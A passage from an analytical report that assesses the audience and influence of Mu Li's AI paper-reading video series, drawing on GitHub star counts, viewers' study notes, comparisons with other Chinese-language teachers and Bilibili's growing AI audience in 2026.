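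The objection is therefore stronger for InstructGPT, where an hour's video can easily replace reading 68 pages, than for the Transformer. Even with InstructGPT, some viewers would never have read the paper. The format aims to make people who have watched several episodes better at reading a paper that nobody has explained to them. Notes on papers the channel covered can't show whether it does. A better test would be to give regular viewers and comparable non-viewers a paper the channel never covered and compare how well each group understood it.

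## How many people it reached and what they did with it

No study of what viewers learned from the channel has been found, so claims about its influence rest on counts, what viewers made from the episodes, and what some of them have said about it.

### Stars, followers and views

No dated figures have turned up for the channel's Bilibili followers, its YouTube subscribers or the views of its main episodes. 爱范儿's *GitHub万星开发者批量入驻，B站加码亿级流量扶持AI开发者* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes the channel as an important way into the field for many developers. It gives no audience figure for Li, though it reports more than 3.1 million views for another creator's AI series.

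By June 2026, GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, Li's index of episodes 33,426 times, according to SourcePulse, including 275 times in the previous 30 days. The total had been about 32,800 in March, so the index was gaining roughly 200 stars a month, compared with an average of about 600 a month since October 2021. Interest has fallen, but several people a day were still bookmarking a list that Li hadn't changed for a year.

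The March figures come from a copy of Li's GitHub profile, mli, which also shows how many users had forked each project (made their own copy of it).

| Project | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dive into Deep Learning*, Chinese edition | 76,500 | 12,200 | 16 |
| Index of the paper readings | 32,800 | 2,800 | 9 |
| *Dive into Deep Learning*, English edition | 28,500 | 5,000 | 18 |
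| MXNet | 20,800 | 6,700 | 32 |
| AutoCut | 7,600 | 800 | 11 |

The index of the paper series has fewer than half as many stars as the Chinese textbook, but more than the English edition or MXNet. Its low share of forks is unsurprising, since it is a list of links and people usually fork a project to run or change its code.

It is hard to estimate the number of viewers from the number of GitHub stars, because people can star the list without watching an episode or watch on Bilibili without visiting GitHub. Star counts also depend on the type of project. Archify, a tool that turns program code into diagrams, passed 100,000 stars within about eight months in 2026, three times what the list had collected in almost five years.

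View counts, if the channel published them, would have similar problems. Someone who watched only a few minutes of an 87-minute episode could count as a view, and someone who needed to watch the Transformer episode three times might count as three. Some followers may have come for the live course and never watched a paper reading.

It would be more useful to know how many viewers stayed to the end, but no such data are available for Li's episodes. 卡普迪姆, the creator with 3.1 million views, makes explanatory videos of about an hour. According to 网易's *GitHub万星大佬扎堆B站当UP主，中文AI开源有了第二主场* (2026), the audience for these videos levels off after six to ten minutes and then stays high until the end. Li's episodes are about as long and on the same site, so his viewers may behave the same way. A viewer who stays to the end can still misunderstand, as the writer of the long CLIP summary did about patch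 size.

### Notes, copies and study lists

Notes are better evidence than stars because someone had to work through the material to write them. One viewer wrote up the Transformer episode in *Reread Attention Is All You Need* in January 2022, three months after the episode came out. Another learner, in *【论文笔记】Transformer*, cited Li's video alongside the original paper and a public implementation in PyTorch, a common deep learning library.

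These second notes include code for multi-head attention. The model divides each word's features among several "heads", each head runs the attention calculation on its own share, and the code then joins the results. The joined list has this length:

*d*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ = *n*ₕₑₐ𝒹ₛ × *d*ₕₑₐ𝒹

In the original Transformer that is 8 × 64 = 512. The learner had evidently gone beyond the video into implementation details, perhaps by adapting the public code. It is impossible to tell how much of the understanding came from Li. The reference list also includes the ResNet, ViT and first GPT papers, which the series covered, but anyone writing about Transformers might cite them.

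The episodes also reached people outside AI research. qxiao's *跟着李沐学AI*, a page on the quantitative finance site BigQuant, combines a link to the BERT episode with the paper and a Chinese translation of its abstract and introduction. The translation, apparently machine-made, has errors that give readers good reason to watch the video as well. It translates BERT's "masked language model" first as 蒙面语言, "language with its face covered", and then in two other ways, and it turns "empirically powerful" into 经验丰富, "experienced". An archived copy of the page shows only 128 visitors.

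Forks, or copies, of the index are weaker evidence because making one takes only a few clicks. Ecosyste.ms' *paper-reading*, a record in a database of open-source projects, describes one user's fork, which has no stars or watchers. Many of the other 2,800 forks may also have none.

The KAUST lab's handbook is still the clearest example of institutional use. No known university course assigns the episodes, and Li reports university use only for the textbook.

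### What viewers say

Two of the people who asked Li questions on Xiaohongshu in September 2026 mentioned his videos, and 网易 included both in its collection of his replies. One had liked the paper readings best in graduate school, now worked in general software, and wanted to move into making AI models run faster. The other had begun a career in AI after watching Li's videos five years earlier. If "five years" is exact, this person watched them in September 2021, the month before the first paper video, and so probably started with the live course.

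Both questioners were addressing Li directly and hoping for an answer, so they were unlikely to criticize the videos. People who had given up on the videos were also less likely to be there. Neither questioner said the series had changed how they read papers, and no interview, blog post or acknowledgement has turned up in which an engineer or researcher says it did.

Published criticism is just as scarce. One could fairly call the series dated, since the paper readings hardly touch AI agents, the software that developers build around them, or AI that helps to improve its successors, all of which people at the same session asked about. One could also object that viewers depend on one presenter's interpretation, although anyone who doubts it can read the paper.

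Whether the series is too slow depends on the viewer. In October 2021, twelve days after Li's first video, someone taking a course on database and big-data papers at Geekbang, a Chinese training site for programmers, commented that they read English papers word by word, at one or two pages an hour. At that speed, the 15-page Transformer paper would take seven and a half to fifteen hours. An 87-minute explanation in Chinese may seem slow to an expert, but it would save this reader most of a working day.

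### Other teachers

The same commenter already used a method for reading papers that they credited to Andrew Ng, a Stanford researcher known for his online courses. Ng advised starting with the abstract, introduction, conclusion and figures. Ten minutes should be enough to find out what a paper is about, and an hour or so to read it. The commenter had tried this on two papers about database systems and found it faster. Li's opening video gives similar advice, so Chinese readers who work this way didn't necessarily learn it from him.

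张子豪 (Zhang Zihao), who publishes on Bilibili as 同济子豪兄, also reads AI papers there. He goes through classic papers sentence by sentence, then reproduces the methods in code. By about 2023 he reported 200,000 followers and three appearances on the site's list of popular videos. He also teaches Chinese versions of two Stanford courses, one on computer vision and one on graph neural networks, and a course on building an image classifier, from collecting the pictures to putting the finished program into use. Li's textbook has runnable code too, but his paper series mainly explains, so someone who wants to build the model straight after the reading may prefer Zhang. Zhang's follower count shows that this kind of teaching could attract a large audience on Bilibili, but it doesn't measure Li's.

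Hung-yi Lee, a professor at National Taiwan University, reaches Chinese-speaking learners through YouTube lectures. TraeAI's *Hung-yi Lee*, an automatically compiled profile, gives no audience figure. He organises his lectures by subject, which suits people who need an overview before they can follow individual papers.

The closest equivalent to Li's short talks on research skills is *GAMES 003 科研素养课*, a course by 彭, 彭 and colleagues. It takes new research students from choosing a topic through experiments to writing. The teachers say they can explain the steps and share their experience, but that having ideas, running experiments and writing well come only with practice. Skill at reading papers probably also comes only with practice, and a video series can do little to change that.

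### The textbook or the paper readings?

Journalists disagree about which part of Li's teaching made his name. 硅星人's *李沐新身份* (2026), a report on his appointment at Aimotion, calls the textbook, which he also taught on Bilibili, the bible that countless AI engineers and researchers started with, but doesn't mention the paper readings. 爱范儿 credits the channel and names the readings first. 网易 credits both, recalling that many people got into deep learning through his course and also waited for new paper readings.

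Learners also use the textbook and the paper-reading series together. One set of notes on the Transformer starts with links to Li's course video, his textbook chapter and his paper reading, and then draws on all three. Where the textbook and the series overlap, as they do on the Transformer, their effects are very hard to separate.

The effect of the episodes themselves is easier to see with papers that Li's live course didn't cover. Viewers who wrote up the CLIP episode and named it as their source were learning something the course hadn't taught them. But they may have needed the course first to follow the episode, so part of the credit may still belong to the course.

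### Bilibili's AI audience in 2026

Bilibili's audience for AI has grown quickly since the regular episodes stopped. 黄青春 (2026) reports in *谁还在意B站？*, an analysis for the business site Huxiu, that people spent 72 per cent more time watching educational videos about AI in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. 爱范儿 reports an increase of 108 per cent for the third quarter. By the second quarter, more than 190 million people a month were watching some kind of AI content, just over half of Bilibili's 371 million monthly users.

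Few of them were there to read research papers. 黄 argues that Bilibili is a place where almost anyone can make things with AI, and is far from a hard-core technical community. The site's first AI creation contest drew 13,400 creators, over 60 per cent of whom weren't professional developers. They made games, animations and joke pictures as well as useful tools. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a new model, hundreds of people were still in a live stream at two in the morning, suggesting prompts and comparing results.

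On 1 December 2026 Bilibili announced a programme for AI developers and researchers. It offers promotion on the order of 100 million views, priority in recommendations, and a faster route to an official "AI engineer" or "AI researcher" label. More than ten developers with at least 10,000 GitHub stars joined at the start. Bilibili reported that the number of AI developers on the site had risen by 87 per cent in a year and that their work received over 17 million views a day.

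爱范儿's report on the programme describes Li as a forerunner who opened his channel in 2021, but doesn't name him among the first participants. The report closely follows Bilibili's announcement, so the praise may come from the company, which has an interest in showing that serious AI teaching has a long history on its site.

None of this growth can simply be credited to Li, because the figures cover a period when he posted little and new models, contests and Bilibili's own promotion were drawing people in. He may have helped make it possible. According to 网易's article on the programme, 卡普迪姆, now a doctoral student at Imperial College London, started learning about language models from Bilibili's early teachers of algorithms. Li would fit that description, but 网易 doesn't name the teachers in that passage.

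### AI as the explainer

Some learners now ask an AI model for the kind of help Li's videos gave. One of them worked through *The Illustrated Transformer*, a popular English introduction, with machine translation and the chatbot Kimi, then published Chinese reading notes as *The lllustrated Transformer*. In *ljg-paper*, lijigang wrote Chinese instructions for an AI agent on how to explain a paper. Under these instructions, a bright outsider should be able to retell the problem, method and main findings afterwards, and an explanation fails if it leaves that reader stuck at any point.

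Universities are trying this too. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the 14 chapters of *Hello, AI* (2026), an introductory course book from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (上海交通大学), on the day of the model's public release. The professor who teaches the course reviewed the text, and the online edition includes an AI reading assistant. These examples don't show how common the practice is, or whether people who use AI this way would otherwise have watched a video.

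Li gave similar advice at the Xiaohongshu session, when a humanities student who hoped to go into quantitative finance asked how to use AI and whether to learn programming. He suggested picking a topic every day and asking an AI twenty questions about it.
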